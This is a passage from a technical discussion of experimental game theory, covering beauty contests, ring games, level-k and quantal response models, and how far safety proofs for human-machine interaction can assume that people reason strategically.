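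Ho, Camerer and Weigelt (1998), in *Iterated Dominance and Iterated Best Response in Experimental "p-Beauty Contests"*, had already estimated what share of players reason to each depth. They assumed that all players think they are one step ahead of everyone else, and they calculated the centre and spread of each group's guesses from those of players who do not reason at all. Nagel and colleagues objected that the results depended heavily on the model's assumptions about what players think of each other. They estimated each group's position directly from the data, and for the newspapers found centres at 33.5, 22.9 and 13.5, compared with the 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8 that one, two and three steps down from 50 would give.

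The groups of guesses fell in similar places for different kinds of people, but the share of people in each group varied. The model put none of the laboratory students in the group nearest to equilibrium, compared with 27% of newspaper entrants and 55% of a sample made up mostly of game theorists and other economists. These figures overstate how many people chose the equilibrium itself, because the group includes guesses of 5 or more. About 13% of newspaper entrants chose the equilibrium. An estimate of how deeply people reason therefore applies only to people like those who were studied.

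Many entrants understood the equilibrium and deliberately avoided it. Nagel and colleagues examined 50 *Spektrum* entries whose comments described the full chain of reasoning. Of these entrants, 21 chose a number between 0 and 1, and 29 chose a higher number. One reader ran his own internet contest with 150 people, and the winning number was 14.81. He then submitted 14.2 to the magazine, narrowly missing the winning entry of 14.7. Watching how people played gave him a far better forecast than assuming common knowledge of rationality would have.

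Some entrants chose dominated numbers for a reason. In the *Expansión* contest, one entrant emailed people asking them to enter 100 and pass the request on, so that the average would rise and he could win with a high number of his own. Entering 100 made sense for someone who wanted to help him, even though it gave them no real chance of winning themselves. Whether an action is dominated depends on the goals in the model, so a proof that assumes people avoid dominated actions also assumes that they are not playing on someone else's behalf.

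### With two players, zero cannot lose

A person who doesn't guess 0 in a large group may have failed to see the argument for it or may doubt that others will follow it. A two-person version removes the second explanation. If the guesses are 20 and 30, the average is 25 and the target is two-thirds of that, or 16.7, so 20 wins. The target is always below the midpoint of two different guesses, so the lower guess is always closer. A player who chooses 0 therefore wins or ties whatever the other player does, and doesn't need to believe anything about them.

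In *The two-person beauty contest*, Grosskopf and Nagel (2008) found that a large majority of players still did not choose 0. Doubts about the other player's rationality cannot justify this. Mistakes do fairly little harm in this game, since a guess of 22 beats anything higher, but guessing 22 instead of 0 gives up some chance of winning and gains nothing.

The two-person game shows that people often miss weak dominance when they have to work it out. This weakens the case for assuming that drivers in the merging game avoid weakly dominated plans. The attentive plan weakly dominates both the stubborn and the cautious plan, so under that assumption only the attentive plan would remain, and designers could prove that merging is safe without assuming equilibrium. A driver who sees a car pull out in front of her has a much easier comparison to make, but designers would need separate evidence about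 merging to rely on that.

### Ring games count the layers directly

A guess of 22 fits several different beliefs, so the guessing game is a poor measure of how far someone trusts others to be rational. *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality* (Kneeland, 2015) uses a more direct test. Four players form a ring, and each chooses one of three actions. Each player's payoff depends on their own action and that of the next player in the ring, so player 1's payoff depends partly on player 2's action, and player 4's partly on player 1's.

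Player 4 has one action that is best whatever player 1 does. Player 3 can find their best action by predicting player 4, player 2 has to predict what player 3 will predict, and player 1 has to go one step further. Each volunteer played all four positions in two games. The games differed only in player 4's payoffs, which made a different action dominant in each. Volunteers who considered only their own payoffs would therefore change their action only when they were player 4. Those who also expected others to be rational would change it when they were player 3 too, and each extra layer of belief would add another position.

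Kneeland found that 93% of the volunteers were rational in the sense of avoiding dominated actions. 71% also believed that others were rational, 44% satisfied three layers of this reasoning, and only 22% satisfied all four. The classification allowed for some mistakes, and 30 of the 116 volunteers departed at least once from the pattern for their assigned type.

These results describe initial play, since volunteers learned nothing about other people's choices until the end. They had to spend at least 90 seconds on each game. Showing the payoff tables in ring order might have prompted people to reason around the ring, so Kneeland also ran sessions with the tables in random order. In those sessions, 10 of 36 volunteers satisfied four layers, compared with 16 of 80 in the main sessions.

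Kneeland lists every choice in the paper's supplement, which makes it possible to count how often people chose the equilibrium action in each position.

| Position | Layers of rationality needed | Equilibrium action, first game | Equilibrium action, second game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 4 | 1 | 97% | 98% |
| Player 3 | 2 | 92% | 75% |
| Player 2 | 3 | 91% | 48% |
| Player 1 | 4 | 86% | 41% |

If we pick a volunteer at random for each position, all four choose the equilibrium action about 70% of the time in the first game and about 15% of the time in the second. The same people play both games, and the equilibrium requires the same depth of reasoning in each. In the first game, however, most people choose the equilibrium action even if they ignore player 4's payoffs.

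An engineer who tested only the first game might conclude that equilibrium is a fairly good assumption for these people. But the assumption would fail if the payoffs changed for somebody two or three places away. A safer test is to change a distant participant's incentives and check whether people respond as the proof implies.

### Inability or doubt?

People may reason only a few steps because they can't follow a longer chain, or because they don't believe others will act on one. Researchers typically assume that ability is the limit, as Friedenberg and Kneeland (2023) note in *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?* In *Bounded Reasoning*, Friedenberg, Kets and Kneeland (2016) separated the two limits in Kneeland's data and found that people stopped being willing to believe in others' rationality before they reached the limit of their ability to reason about others.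 The newspaper readers who worked out the equilibrium and then guessed higher fit this explanation, but in the two-person game some people also missed their own best action.

If people depart from equilibrium because they doubt others, a designer can help by telling them exactly what the machine will do, as it would help in the centipede game. That won't help someone who cannot see which of their own actions is best.

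### How many rounds a proof can assume

A proof that assumes players carry out three rounds of iterated dominance excludes what most people did in these two experiments. Over half of Kneeland's volunteers showed fewer than three layers of reasoning, and at least half of the first guesses in Nagel's two-thirds sessions were too high to survive three rounds.

Requiring two rounds of reasoning would exclude 29% of Kneeland's volunteers. That might be acceptable for a claim about average performance if the designers have measured the rate among their own users, but the departure is too common to ignore in a safety proof. The exact figure may not carry over to other situations, since the choice of game can strongly affect how many layers of rationality people appear to satisfy (Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues, 2021). In the lecture slides *Dominance-Solvable Games*, Wang (2025) similarly summarizes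 experiments since 1995 as showing that nearly everyone obeys one round and the median is two, although he suspects that this is oversimplified.

That leaves one round, in which the proof assumes only that people avoid their own dominated actions, and nothing about what they believe about others. Even this assumption holds only when the actions are easy to compare. As player 4, Kneeland's volunteers could read their best action from a small table, and 6 of their 232 choices (2.6%) were dominated. In Nagel's two-thirds sessions, about 10% of choices were dominated, and in the two-person game most people chose a dominated number.

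Some people also choose dominated actions knowingly. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. People who cooperate might care about the other player, in which case cooperating is not dominated for them. Healy (2024) therefore asked players how they ranked the outcomes and what they expected the other player to do. Many of those who cooperated knew that defecting would get them an outcome they liked more.

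A guarantee that something never happens cannot rest on one round either, unless something besides people's rationality prevents the dominated action. If ten people each make one such decision independently with an error rate of 2.6%, there is a 23% chance that at least one chooses a dominated action.

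## Level-k models: can a person's depth of reasoning be measured and reused?

Level-k models turn the pattern in Nagel's guessing games into a prediction for any game. In these models, each person has a level, the number of times they work out a best response before choosing. If an engineer could measure someone's level in one situation and rely on it in another, a proof could leave out most of the actions that person might otherwise take.

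### One game, four levels

In *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication* (2014), Georganas, Healy and Weber designed a game that separates the levels cleanly. Two players each choose a number from 1 to 7. A player who chooses 1, 2 or 3 wins $10 from the other player if the other's number is exactly one higher. Choosing 4 also wins $10 against 5, 6 or 7. If both choose 1, they get $1 each. A player who chooses 7 against another 7, or 1 against a 7, loses $11. Every other combination pays nothing.

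In the simplest level-k model, a level-0 player chooses at random, with every action equally likely. A player at level k ≥ 1 believes that the opponent is at level k − 1 and chooses the action a that maximises

u(a, sₖ₋₁),

where u is the player's expected payoff and sₖ₋₁ is what an opponent at level k − 1 does.

| Number | Wins $10 against | Average payoff against a random choice | Who should choose it | Students who chose it |
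|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | $0 | Level 4 and above | 29% |
| 2 | 3 | $0 | Level 3 | 10% |
| 3 | 4 | $0 | Level 2 | 20% |
| 4 | 5, 6 and 7 | $2.86 | Level 1 | 33% |
| 5, 6 or 7 | Nothing | −$1.43 to −$3.00 | Level 0 only | 8% |

A level-1 player chooses 4 because 4 does best against a random choice. A level-2 player expects 4 and chooses 3, and a level-3 player expects 3 and chooses 2. Players at level 4 and above choose 1. The only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose 1.

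It seems odd that a level-3 player should overlook the existence of level-1 players. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, proposed a version in which players expect a mixture of all the levels below their own. The share of people at level k follows a Poisson distribution,

f(k) = τᵏe^(−τ) / k!,

where τ is the average level. A player at level k knows the relative sizes of the lower groups but overlooks everyone at level k or above, so they believe that the share of opponents at a lower level h is

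gₖ(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)].

They then best-respond to that mixture. With τ = 1.5, 22% of people are at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2, 13% at level 3 and 7% higher. A level-3 player expects 28% of opponents to be at level 0, 41% at level 1 and 31% at level 2. Against that mixture, choosing 3 earns $4.14 on average and choosing 2 earns $3.10, so the level-3 player chooses 3, whereas the simpler model predicts 2. The two versions make the same predictions for levels 1 and 2 here, but a person's measured level depends on which version the researcher uses.

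### How researchers assigned people to levels

A single choice can match a level by accident, so researchers usually have each person play many games without feedback and find the rule that best fits all their choices. Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson did this in 1994 with ten games in which each player had three actions. In Georganas and colleagues' summary of the results, about 25% of the players were at level 1, 50% were at level 2 and 25% played the Nash equilibrium, with almost nobody at level 0.

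These shares depend on which decision rules the researcher allows. Stahl and Wilson (1995), in a closely related experiment with 48 people and 12 games, added a "worldly" type who best-responds to a mixture of level-1 and equilibrium players. Level 2 then almost disappeared from the estimates. Costa-Gomes and Crawford suspected in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games* (2006) that this rejection of level 2 was a mistake.

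Choices alone often cannot distinguish two decision rules, but the information people look at may help. In *Cognition and Behavior in Normal-Form Games*, Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta (2000) hid the payoffs of 18 games behind boxes. Players could open the boxes one at a time, as often as they liked, and software recorded the order. A level-1 player needs only their own payoffs, whereas a level-2 player also has to look up the partner's. They compared nine rules, including maximising the pair's total payoff and deleting the partner's dominated actions. On choices alone, several rules explained substantial shares of the players. With the look-ups included, levels 1 and 2 accounted for 65–90% of players, depending on how far one trusts the model of how people search.

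Costa-Gomes and Crawford then used 16 two-person guessing games in which the rules predict very different numbers. Each player has a range of allowed guesses and a target, and earns more the closer their guess is to the target times the other player's guess. Suppose you may guess from 100 to 500 with a target of 0.7, and your partner may guess from 300 to 900 with a target of 1.3. At level 1 you expect your partner to guess 600, the midpoint of their range, so you guess 420. At level 2 you expect your partner to guess 390, which is 1.3 times the midpoint of your range, so you guess 273. At level 3 you guess 382, and in equilibrium you guess 210. With hundreds of possible guesses in each game, someone who repeatedly guesses one rule's exact number is very unlikely to be doing so by chance.

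Of the 88 students who played these 16 games, 43 matched one rule exactly in at least 7. The table also shows the rule that best fit each student. It then shows which classifications remained after Costa-Gomes and Crawford added look-up data and checked whether each rule explained the student's guesses better than chance or another student's guesses did.

| Rule | Exact match in at least 7 games | Best-fitting rule | After further checks |
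|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 20 | 43 | 29 |
| Level 2 | 12 | 20 | 14 |
| Level 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Delete dominated guesses once, then treat the rest as equally likely | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Equilibrium | 8 | 14 | 10 |
| Best response to what the others really did | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Unclassified | 45 | 0 | 33 |

This is strong evidence that some people reason this way. The 20 clearest level-1 players made exactly the level-1 guess 68% of the time. But 33 of the 88 students followed no rule reliably enough to be classified. The experiment also screened its participants in ways that a designer cannot screen the public. It recruited from quantitative courses and sent away about 20% of the people in its main sessions, mostly for failing a test of the instructions.

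### Does a person keep the same level?

For a proof, whether a person at level 2 in one situation will be at level 2 in the next matters more than how many people are at level 2 today. The group averages look encouraging. Camerer and colleagues estimated τ, the average level, separately for 60 games of several kinds, and half of the estimates lay between 0.98 and 2.21. But an average can stay the same while individuals move between levels.

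Georganas and colleagues tested whether a person's level stays the same across different kinds of games. They had 116 Ohio State University students play four undercutting games, of the kind described above, and six guessing games like those of Costa-Gomes and Crawford. The students' levels in the two families of games matched 27.3% of the time, slightly less than the 29.4% expected if the levels were unrelated.

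| Games compared | Same level in both | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| One undercutting game and another | 57.6% | 26.3% |
| One guessing game and another | 34.7% | 31.1% |
| All undercutting games and all guessing games | 27.3% | 29.4% |

The students' ranking did not carry over between the two families of games either. A stable ranking would have been useful even if levels rose and fell with the difficulty of the game. In 22.7% of all pairs of students, the same student had the higher level in both families, and in 25.0% the order reversed. Tests of intelligence, memory and reading emotions from photographs of eyes mostly did not help predict levels.

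Students' levels were fairly stable across the undercutting games, which are nearly identical to one another. Even so, predicting a student's level in one game from their level in another would be wrong about four times in ten. In the guessing games, even the distribution of levels across the group varied from game to game, with the share of students classified at level 0 ranging from 1% to 43%.

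Some of the apparent instability may be measurement error. Georganas and colleagues note that the level-1 rule fits a wide spread of choices moderately well, so the method tends to classify people as level-1 even if they choose at random. They also cite Chen, Huang and Wang, who tracked players' eye movements in guessing games on a two-dimensional grid. When the researchers repeatedly resampled each player's data, only 8 of 17 received the same classification at least 95% of the time. A verifier has the same problem whether a person's level changes or cannot be measured reliably.

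Some results are more favourable. Stahl and Wilson classed 35 of their 48 players as stable, but a player needed only a 15% probability, based on the later games, of still being the same type. Chong, Camerer and Ho studied 22 games and found that people's average level in the first half explained 37% of the variation in the second, which is respectable for a psychological measure but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

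### Stakes and opponents

As in Kneeland's ring games, a person may stop at a low level because their ability is limited or because they doubt the opponent's reasoning. Only limited ability would give a designer a fixed upper limit on the person's depth of reasoning, since beliefs can change when the person faces a different opponent.

Georganas and colleagues had each student play against three opponents: someone chosen at random, the person with the highest total score on the tests, and the person with the lowest. In the undercutting games, students made more equilibrium choices and fewer level-1 and level-2 choices against the high scorer than against the low scorer. The guessing games showed no such pattern. Neither a student's test scores nor their level against the randomly chosen opponent predicted whether they adjusted their play.

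People may also reason further when more money is at stake. Camerer and colleagues report number-guessing games with an equilibrium of 72 and stakes of either $1 or $4 per person in each round. The estimated τ was about twice as high at the higher stakes. This is weak evidence, since only 14 people played for $4 and the uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap slightly. Camerer and colleagues also found that people sometimes reasoned through more steps when asked what they expected others to do.

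These results make it risky to treat a person's observed level as the limit of their reasoning. Costa-Gomes and Crawford trained another group of students to follow a particular rule and paid them for playing well against a computer whose strategy the students knew. A large majority could identify the right guesses for any of the main rules, including equilibrium. So most of the untrained students who guessed at level 1 or 2 could probably have reasoned at a higher level.

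### Changing level 0 changes the prediction

Every prediction in these models starts from an assumption about level 0, even though hardly anyone seems to play at that level. In the merging game, whether a level-2 driver is safe can depend on this assumption.

Suppose first that level 0 is random, so a level-0 driver picks each of the four plans with equal probability and brakes for a merging car half the time. Merging then gives the car an average payoff of −3.5, so a level-1 car waits. A level-2 driver expects the car to wait, which makes the attentive and stubborn plans equally good for her. She may therefore choose the stubborn plan under this model, and the proof that merging is safe fails.

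Now suppose level-0 drivers always brake for a merging car. A level-1 car merges, since it gets 3 instead of 1. A level-2 driver expects this and chooses the attentive or the cautious plan. She brakes under both, so the proof works. Her level and her payoffs are the same as before.

In the cognitive-hierarchy version, the driver is safe even when level 0 is random, because a level-2 driver still expects some level-0 cars, which merge half the time, and so strictly prefers the attentive plan. Camerer and colleagues point out that random level-0 players sometimes trigger every threat, which rules out threats that are not credible. *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* (2023) offers another solution for games with successive moves, by letting players revise their beliefs about an opponent after seeing the opponent's moves. A driver who had expected the car to wait could then change her mind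 when it pulled out.

The same problem comes up in applied research. Georganas studied auctions in which the winner can resell the item, and found that a level-k model fitted bids much better than Nash equilibrium did. In another version of their paper, Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015) explain that this result depends on level-0 bidders bidding at random. If they bid truthfully, the level-k model makes the same predictions as Nash equilibrium. In hide-and-seek games, where one player picks a labelled hiding place and the other has to find it, Crawford and Iriberri got a good fit by assuming that level-0 players favour places that stand out.

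Researchers can reasonably choose a level-0 rule to suit the setting, but this freedom weakens any guarantee that depends on the rule. With no restriction, the model can fit anything, because one could define level 0 as whatever people did. Choosing the rule in advance doesn't guarantee good predictions either. *S Equilibrium* (2023) reports two three-player games for which the standard level-k model predicts the same choices in both games at every level. People played the two games differently, by far too much to be chance.

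### The case for level-k

Costa-Gomes and Crawford claim less for the level-k model than a verifier would need. They present it as a description of how people respond to an unfamiliar game, and argue that the predictable part of people's departures from equilibrium comes almost entirely from level-k thinking. To check whether they had missed an important rule, they compared each student's best-fitting rule with 87 alternatives, each built from one other student's guesses. They found no large group following some other rule.

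They can also answer the evidence on stability. Their own experiment had longer instructions and tested whether people could work out best responses. Nearly half of the guesses matched a level or the equilibrium exactly, compared with 14% in the guessing games of Georganas and colleagues, who agree that the preparation may explain the difference. On this view, level-k is one of several ways in which people approach a game, and they use it under the right conditions. The choice of level 0 may also matter less in some games than the critics suggest. In the undercutting games, for instance, a different rule for level 0 changes everyone's level but not their ranking.

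A level-k model can be useful even if people's levels change, as long as researchers can predict the changes, but nobody has a reliable rule for doing so yet. Georganas and colleagues re-examined the individual games in Costa-Gomes and Crawford's data and found that a person's level matched from one game to another only 41.9% of the time. And if people use level-k reasoning mainly after practising best responses, it poorly describes a member of the public who meets a machine without preparation. More recent work has extended the model without settling these problems. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026), for example, studies how levels change with experience in the group as a whole, not in individuals.

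### Can a proof assume that someone is at most level 2?

Taken literally, "at most level 2" includes level 0. A level-0 player who chooses at random might take any action, so a guarantee that something never happens would have to cover every action, as it would under the worst-case assumption.

Excluding level 0 makes the assumption very strong. In the undercutting game, it leaves only two numbers, 4 for level 1 and 3 for level 2. A designer could then prove that a machine that always chooses 3 never loses money, since 3 beats 4 and ties with 3. But 10% of the students chose 2, which would have cost the machine $10. Choosing 2 would be even worse for the machine, because 29% of the students chose 1. No choice in this game is safe against every possible opponent, so a designer who wants such a proof has to exclude a choice that real people made.

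Raising the limit, even to level 100, would not fix this, because the proof would still miss people whose choices no level above 0 predicts. Camerer and colleagues found three games in Stahl and Wilson's data in which people often chose the Nash equilibrium action even though no number of steps from a random level 0 leads to it.

Designers who want to rely on some reasoning by the user can make the weaker assumption that people avoid their own dominated actions. Equilibrium players and anyone at level 1 or above do so, because they best-respond to some belief. The assumption therefore does not depend on a level-0 rule, but it can still fail. When Georganas and colleagues changed the payoffs of a guessing game so that one guess was always best, very few players chose it.

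Level-k models are more useful for finding test cases. An engineer can pick several plausible level-0 rules, work out what people at levels 1, 2 and 3 would do under each, and test the system against all of them. In the merging game, one of these test cases is the stubborn driver who expects the car to wait. If the system fails such a test, the designers have found a problem worth fixing, even if they don't know how many drivers are at level 2. Passing the tests doesn't guarantee that the system can handle a driver who reasons in some other way.

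## Quantal response: people as noisy optimisers

In a level-k model, people calculate their best response exactly but may be wrong about what others will do. Quantal response equilibrium instead assumes that people know how often others choose each action but don't always pick their own best one.

### The logit rule

The idea comes from psychology experiments in which people judged which of two lights was brighter or which of two sounds was louder. People's answers followed the difference in intensity but became erratic when the difference was small (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018, *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*). Economists replaced intensity with expected payoff.

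The most common version is the logit rule. If action a has expected payoff u(a), its probability is

P(a) = exp(λu(a)) / Σ exp(λu(b)),

where λ is the precision and the sum covers all the available actions b. With only two actions, the worse one has probability 1/(1 + exp(λΔ)), where Δ is how much less it pays.

Adding the same amount to every payoff doesn't change the choice probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between payoffs. But the value of λ depends on the units. A λ of 5 for payoffs in dollars is equivalent to a λ of 0.05 for payoffs in cents, and doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ.

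In a game, each player's expected payoffs depend on how the others choose, and the others choose noisily too. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, defined a quantal response equilibrium as a set of choice probabilities in which each player responds noisily to the others' actual probabilities. They proved that such an equilibrium always exists. Under the logit rule, the equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium as the noise goes to zero.

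For games with successive moves, *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998) applies the rule separately at each decision. In the merging game, this suits a driver who is watching the road. Once the car has merged, she gets −10 if she holds her speed, which is 12 less than the 2 she could have had. A driver who has stopped looking is better modelled as choosing a whole plan in advance. If she expected the car to merge one time in ten, the stubborn plan would average only 1.2 less than the attentive plan, so the model would predict it much more often.

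### Matching pennies with one payoff raised

*Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (Goeree and Holt, 2001) tested a prediction of Nash equilibrium. In the basic game, a row player chooses Top or Bottom while a column player chooses Left or Right. The row player gets 80 cents for Top-Left or Bottom-Right and 40 cents otherwise. The column player gets 40 cents when the row player gets 80, and 80 cents when the row player gets 40. A predictable player would lose out, so in the only Nash equilibrium both players choose at random with equal probabilities.

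Raising the row player's payoff for Top-Left from 80 cents to $3.20 makes Top look much more attractive, but in equilibrium she still chooses it half the time. If she chose it more often, the column player would always choose Right, and she would then do better with Bottom. Her probabilities have to keep the column player indifferent between Left and Right, and his payoffs have not changed. Instead, he adjusts by choosing Left only one time in eight.

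Fifty students played each version once, 25 in each role. Goeree and Holt also lowered the Top-Left payoff to 44 cents. The table compares their results with Nash equilibrium and with a logit equilibrium calculated for λ = 5 per dollar.

| Row player's payoff for Top-Left | Top: Nash | Top: logit | Top: students | Left: Nash | Left: logit | Left: students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.80 | 50% | 50% | 48% | 50% | 50% | 48% |
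| $3.20 | 50% | 82% | 96% | 12.5% | 22% | 16% |
| $0.44 | 50% | 36% | 8% | 91% | 64% | 80% |

To check the logit figures for the $3.20 game, write p for the probability of Top and q for the probability of Left. In dollars, Top pays the row player 3.2q − 0.4 more than Bottom, and Right pays the column player 0.8p − 0.4 more than Left. An equilibrium has to satisfy both

p = 1/(1 + exp(−5(3.2q − 0.4))) and q = 1/(1 + exp(5(0.8p − 0.4))).

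The solution is p = 0.82 and q = 0.22. When Left is played 22% of the time, Top is worth about 30 cents more than Bottom. Multiplying $0.30 by 5 gives 1.5, which the logit rule turns into an 82% probability of choosing Top. A noisy optimiser therefore still chooses Bottom 18% of the time. A 30-cent gap is impossible in Nash equilibrium, because a perfect optimiser facing it would always choose Top.

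The logit equilibrium correctly predicts the direction of both changes, but the students reacted more strongly than it predicts. No value of λ raises the prediction for Top above 85% in the $3.20 game or lowers it below 34% in the 44-cent game. The column players' choices fit a λ of about 4.5 per dollar, given how the row players actually played, but fitting the row players' choices in the $3.20 game would require about 28.

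One likely reason is that the students played only once, so they could not learn from experience how often others would choose each action. For one-off games, Goeree and Holt favour models in which people reason about each other with noise at every step, and more noise at higher steps. These models are close to a noisy form of level-k.

When people play repeatedly, the error is in the opposite direction. The economist Jack Ochs ran similar games for 56 to 64 rounds with changing opponents. *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002) reports that his row players also favoured the action with the raised payoff, but by less than the logit equilibrium predicts.

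### Cheap mistakes are common

Under the logit rule, choices depend on how much better one action is than another, not only on which is better, as in standard theory. Goeree and Holt's results suggest that the size of the difference matters a great deal.

In one of their games, the traveller's dilemma, two people each name a number of cents from 180 to 300. Both receive the lower number, and whoever named it also gets a bonus R from the other. Each player wants to be just below the other, so the only Nash equilibrium is 180, whatever the size of R. With R = 180, almost 80% of the students chose 180, and the average was 201. With R = 5, about the same share chose 300, and the average was 280. When R is small, naming too high a number loses a player little money, and once some people are likely to do so, it makes sense for others to name high numbers too.

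Similarly, players are more likely to carry out a threat when doing so costs them less. In another game, the first player chooses between a safe option and a risky one that lowers the second player's payoff. If the first player takes the risk, the second can pay to punish them. When punishing cost 40 cents, 88% of first players took the risk, and nobody punished them. When it cost 2 cents, about a third of first players stayed safe, a third took the risk and were punished, and a third took it and went unpunished, so about half of the second players who could punish did so. With λ = 5 per dollar, the logit rule predicts that players will make a 2-cent mistake 48% of the time and a 40-cent mistake 12% of the time.

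The 2-cent punishments may have been deliberate. Goeree and Holt point out that the second players had just lost money and may have been angry. In a model that includes only money, anger counts as noise, so the estimated λ partly measures whatever the modeller left out.

Backward induction rules out both punishments, but only the one that was expensive for the punisher was rare. If a proof assumes that people will avoid an action, its reliability therefore depends on how much they would lose by taking it.

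### Does one precision fit several games?

An engineer can estimate λ only from situations that researchers have observed, so the model is useful for verification only if λ carries over to new ones. It sometimes does. Goeree and colleagues apply λ = 0.4 to two experiments in which Russell Cooper and colleagues matched players at random. In a prisoner's dilemma, the model predicts that about 22% will cooperate, and 20–25% did so in the later rounds. In the other game, each player wants to get their own way, but both lose out if neither gives in. The model predicts that people will give in about 39% of the time, and they did so 37% of the time, whereas the comparable Nash equilibrium predicts 25%.

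The model can also predict the effect of a change in the game better than Nash equilibrium does. In a volunteer's dilemma, everyone in a group gains 0.8 if at least one person volunteers, and each volunteer gives up 0.2. Nash equilibrium predicts that the chance of no one volunteering rises from 12.5% in groups of three to 22% in groups of twelve. In the laboratory, this outcome became steadily rarer over that range. A logit equilibrium with fixed λ predicts that it will eventually become rarer, because each person always has some chance of volunteering, however large the group.

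Quantal response equilibrium fits some other games badly. Goeree and colleagues (2002) designed a version of matching pennies in which each player chooses between a safe action and a risky one. If players care only about average earnings, and mistakes that lose the same amount are equally likely, then the column player chooses the risky action at least half the time in every quantal response equilibrium. In the experiment, column players chose it only 35% of the time, and less than half the time in each of the six sessions.

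Goeree and colleagues fixed this by allowing for risk aversion, a preference for safer payoffs even when their average is lower. They measured risk aversion with a number r, which they estimated together with the noise for three sets of experiments. They report the noise as μ, which is 1/λ.

| Experiments | Risk aversion (r) | Noise (μ) | Precision (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ochs's matching pennies | 0.42 | 0.010 | 100 |
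| Safe and risky actions | 0.44 | 0.150 | 7 |
| Four games by McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber | 0.43 | 0.042 | 24 |

Risk aversion hardly changes, but the precision varies by a factor of 15. Goeree and colleagues attribute this to differences in payoff scales, participants and procedures. Some of the variation may come from the units, since Ochs paid people in lottery tickets, and Goeree and colleagues found no obvious way to put all the payoffs on the same scale. An engineer would have the same difficulty converting a precision per dollar into one for road accidents.

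Fitted precision also changes within an experiment as players gain experience, so Westveld and Hoff let the noise in the centipede game vary from one match to the next. Larger stakes don't reliably reduce the noise. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber multiplied the row player's payoffs by four, which should have made her choices less noisy. She chose the action with the raised payoff about 63% of the time before the change and 59% after it, and the researchers concluded that the effects they had expected did not appear. Goeree and colleagues can explain this with risk aversion, which offsets the reduction in noise. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people make proportionally fewer mistakes as the stakes rise.

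### The objection that the model can fit anything

By the early 2000s, quantal response equilibrium had fitted data from auctions, bargaining and many other games. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) asked how much this success meant. The general form of the model adds a random disturbance to the payoff of each action, and the player picks the action with the highest resulting payoff. The disturbances must average zero, but their distribution is otherwise unrestricted. Haile and colleagues proved that if the researcher may choose the distribution, the model can reproduce any set of choice probabilities in any single game, as long as every action has a nonzero probability.

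In the merging game, for example, suppose that 70% of drivers hold their speed when the car merges, although this gives them −10 and braking would give them 2. Let the disturbance to the payoff from holding speed be +13 in 70% of encounters and −30.3 in the rest, which averages zero, and leave the payoff from braking undisturbed. Holding speed then looks worth 3 in 70% of encounters, which is better than the 2 from braking. The model therefore fits the 70% rate perfectly, even though most drivers are choosing to crash.

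This example gives the two actions' disturbances different distributions. Haile and colleagues showed that requiring the same distribution for every action still doesn't restrict the model if the disturbances can be related to each other. Applied work usually assumes that the disturbances are independent and identically distributed, as they are under the logit rule, and this does restrict the model. Haile and colleagues accept this but note that the assumption can be unrealistic. For instance, similar actions probably have similar disturbances, and larger payoffs may have larger ones. They also point out that researchers typically estimate a new λ for each version of a game, which makes a good fit less impressive.

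Goeree, Holt and Palfrey replied in 2005 with a restricted version called regular quantal response equilibrium. It sets four conditions on how people respond to expected payoffs:

- Every action has a probability above zero.
- Probabilities change smoothly as payoffs change.
- An action becomes more likely when its own expected payoff rises and the others stay the same.
- Actions with higher expected payoffs are more likely than actions with lower ones.

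The driver who crashes 70% of the time breaks the last condition. In the $3.20 matching pennies game, the same condition implies that Top is at least as likely as Bottom and that Left has a probability between 12.5% and 50%. The students chose Top 96% of the time and Left 16% of the time. These choices fit the regular version, but no logit equilibrium with a single λ fits them.

The reply successfully defends the theory. The regular version can be falsified, and the game with safe and risky actions does falsify it if people care only about average earnings. Allowing for risk aversion gives the model more freedom, but the similar estimates of r across experiments suggest that this freedom isn't the only reason the model fits. The four conditions are still too weak for a verifier. They imply only that a driver with two options makes the worse choice less than half the time. To conclude that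 she makes it one time in a thousand, an engineer has to assume a particular formula and a value for λ.

### What a verifier can prove

In a proof about one person and one machine, the machine's strategy is fixed, so an engineer can model just the person's noisy response to it instead of solving for a quantal response equilibrium. The model treats the person as a source of randomness with known probabilities, so the engineer can calculate how likely the system is to reach a dangerous state.

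Designing the machine's strategy is harder than checking it. Milec, Černý and colleagues (2020) proved in *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* that finding the best strategy against a noisy opponent in a game with successive moves is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. The best strategy can include dominated actions, because these can steer the opponent towards mistakes that help the machine. Some security patrols are planned by optimising against noisy attackers in this way.

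If several people respond to one another as well as to the machine, the engineer does need an equilibrium. Some games have several, and a proof would have to cover them all. Zhang and Mazumdar (2025), in *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics*, combine quantal response with risk aversion and give conditions under which a two-player game has exactly one equilibrium. Under a somewhat stronger condition, a small change in the payoffs changes predicted behaviour only slightly. This would help an engineer who knows people's goals only roughly, if real people are noisy and risk-averse enough to meet the conditions.

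For a single decision, the logit rule gives a simple bound. Suppose action a pays the person Δ less than action b. Dividing one probability by the other gives

P(a) / P(b) = exp(−λΔ).

The two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so

P(a) ≤ 1 / (1 + exp(λΔ)).

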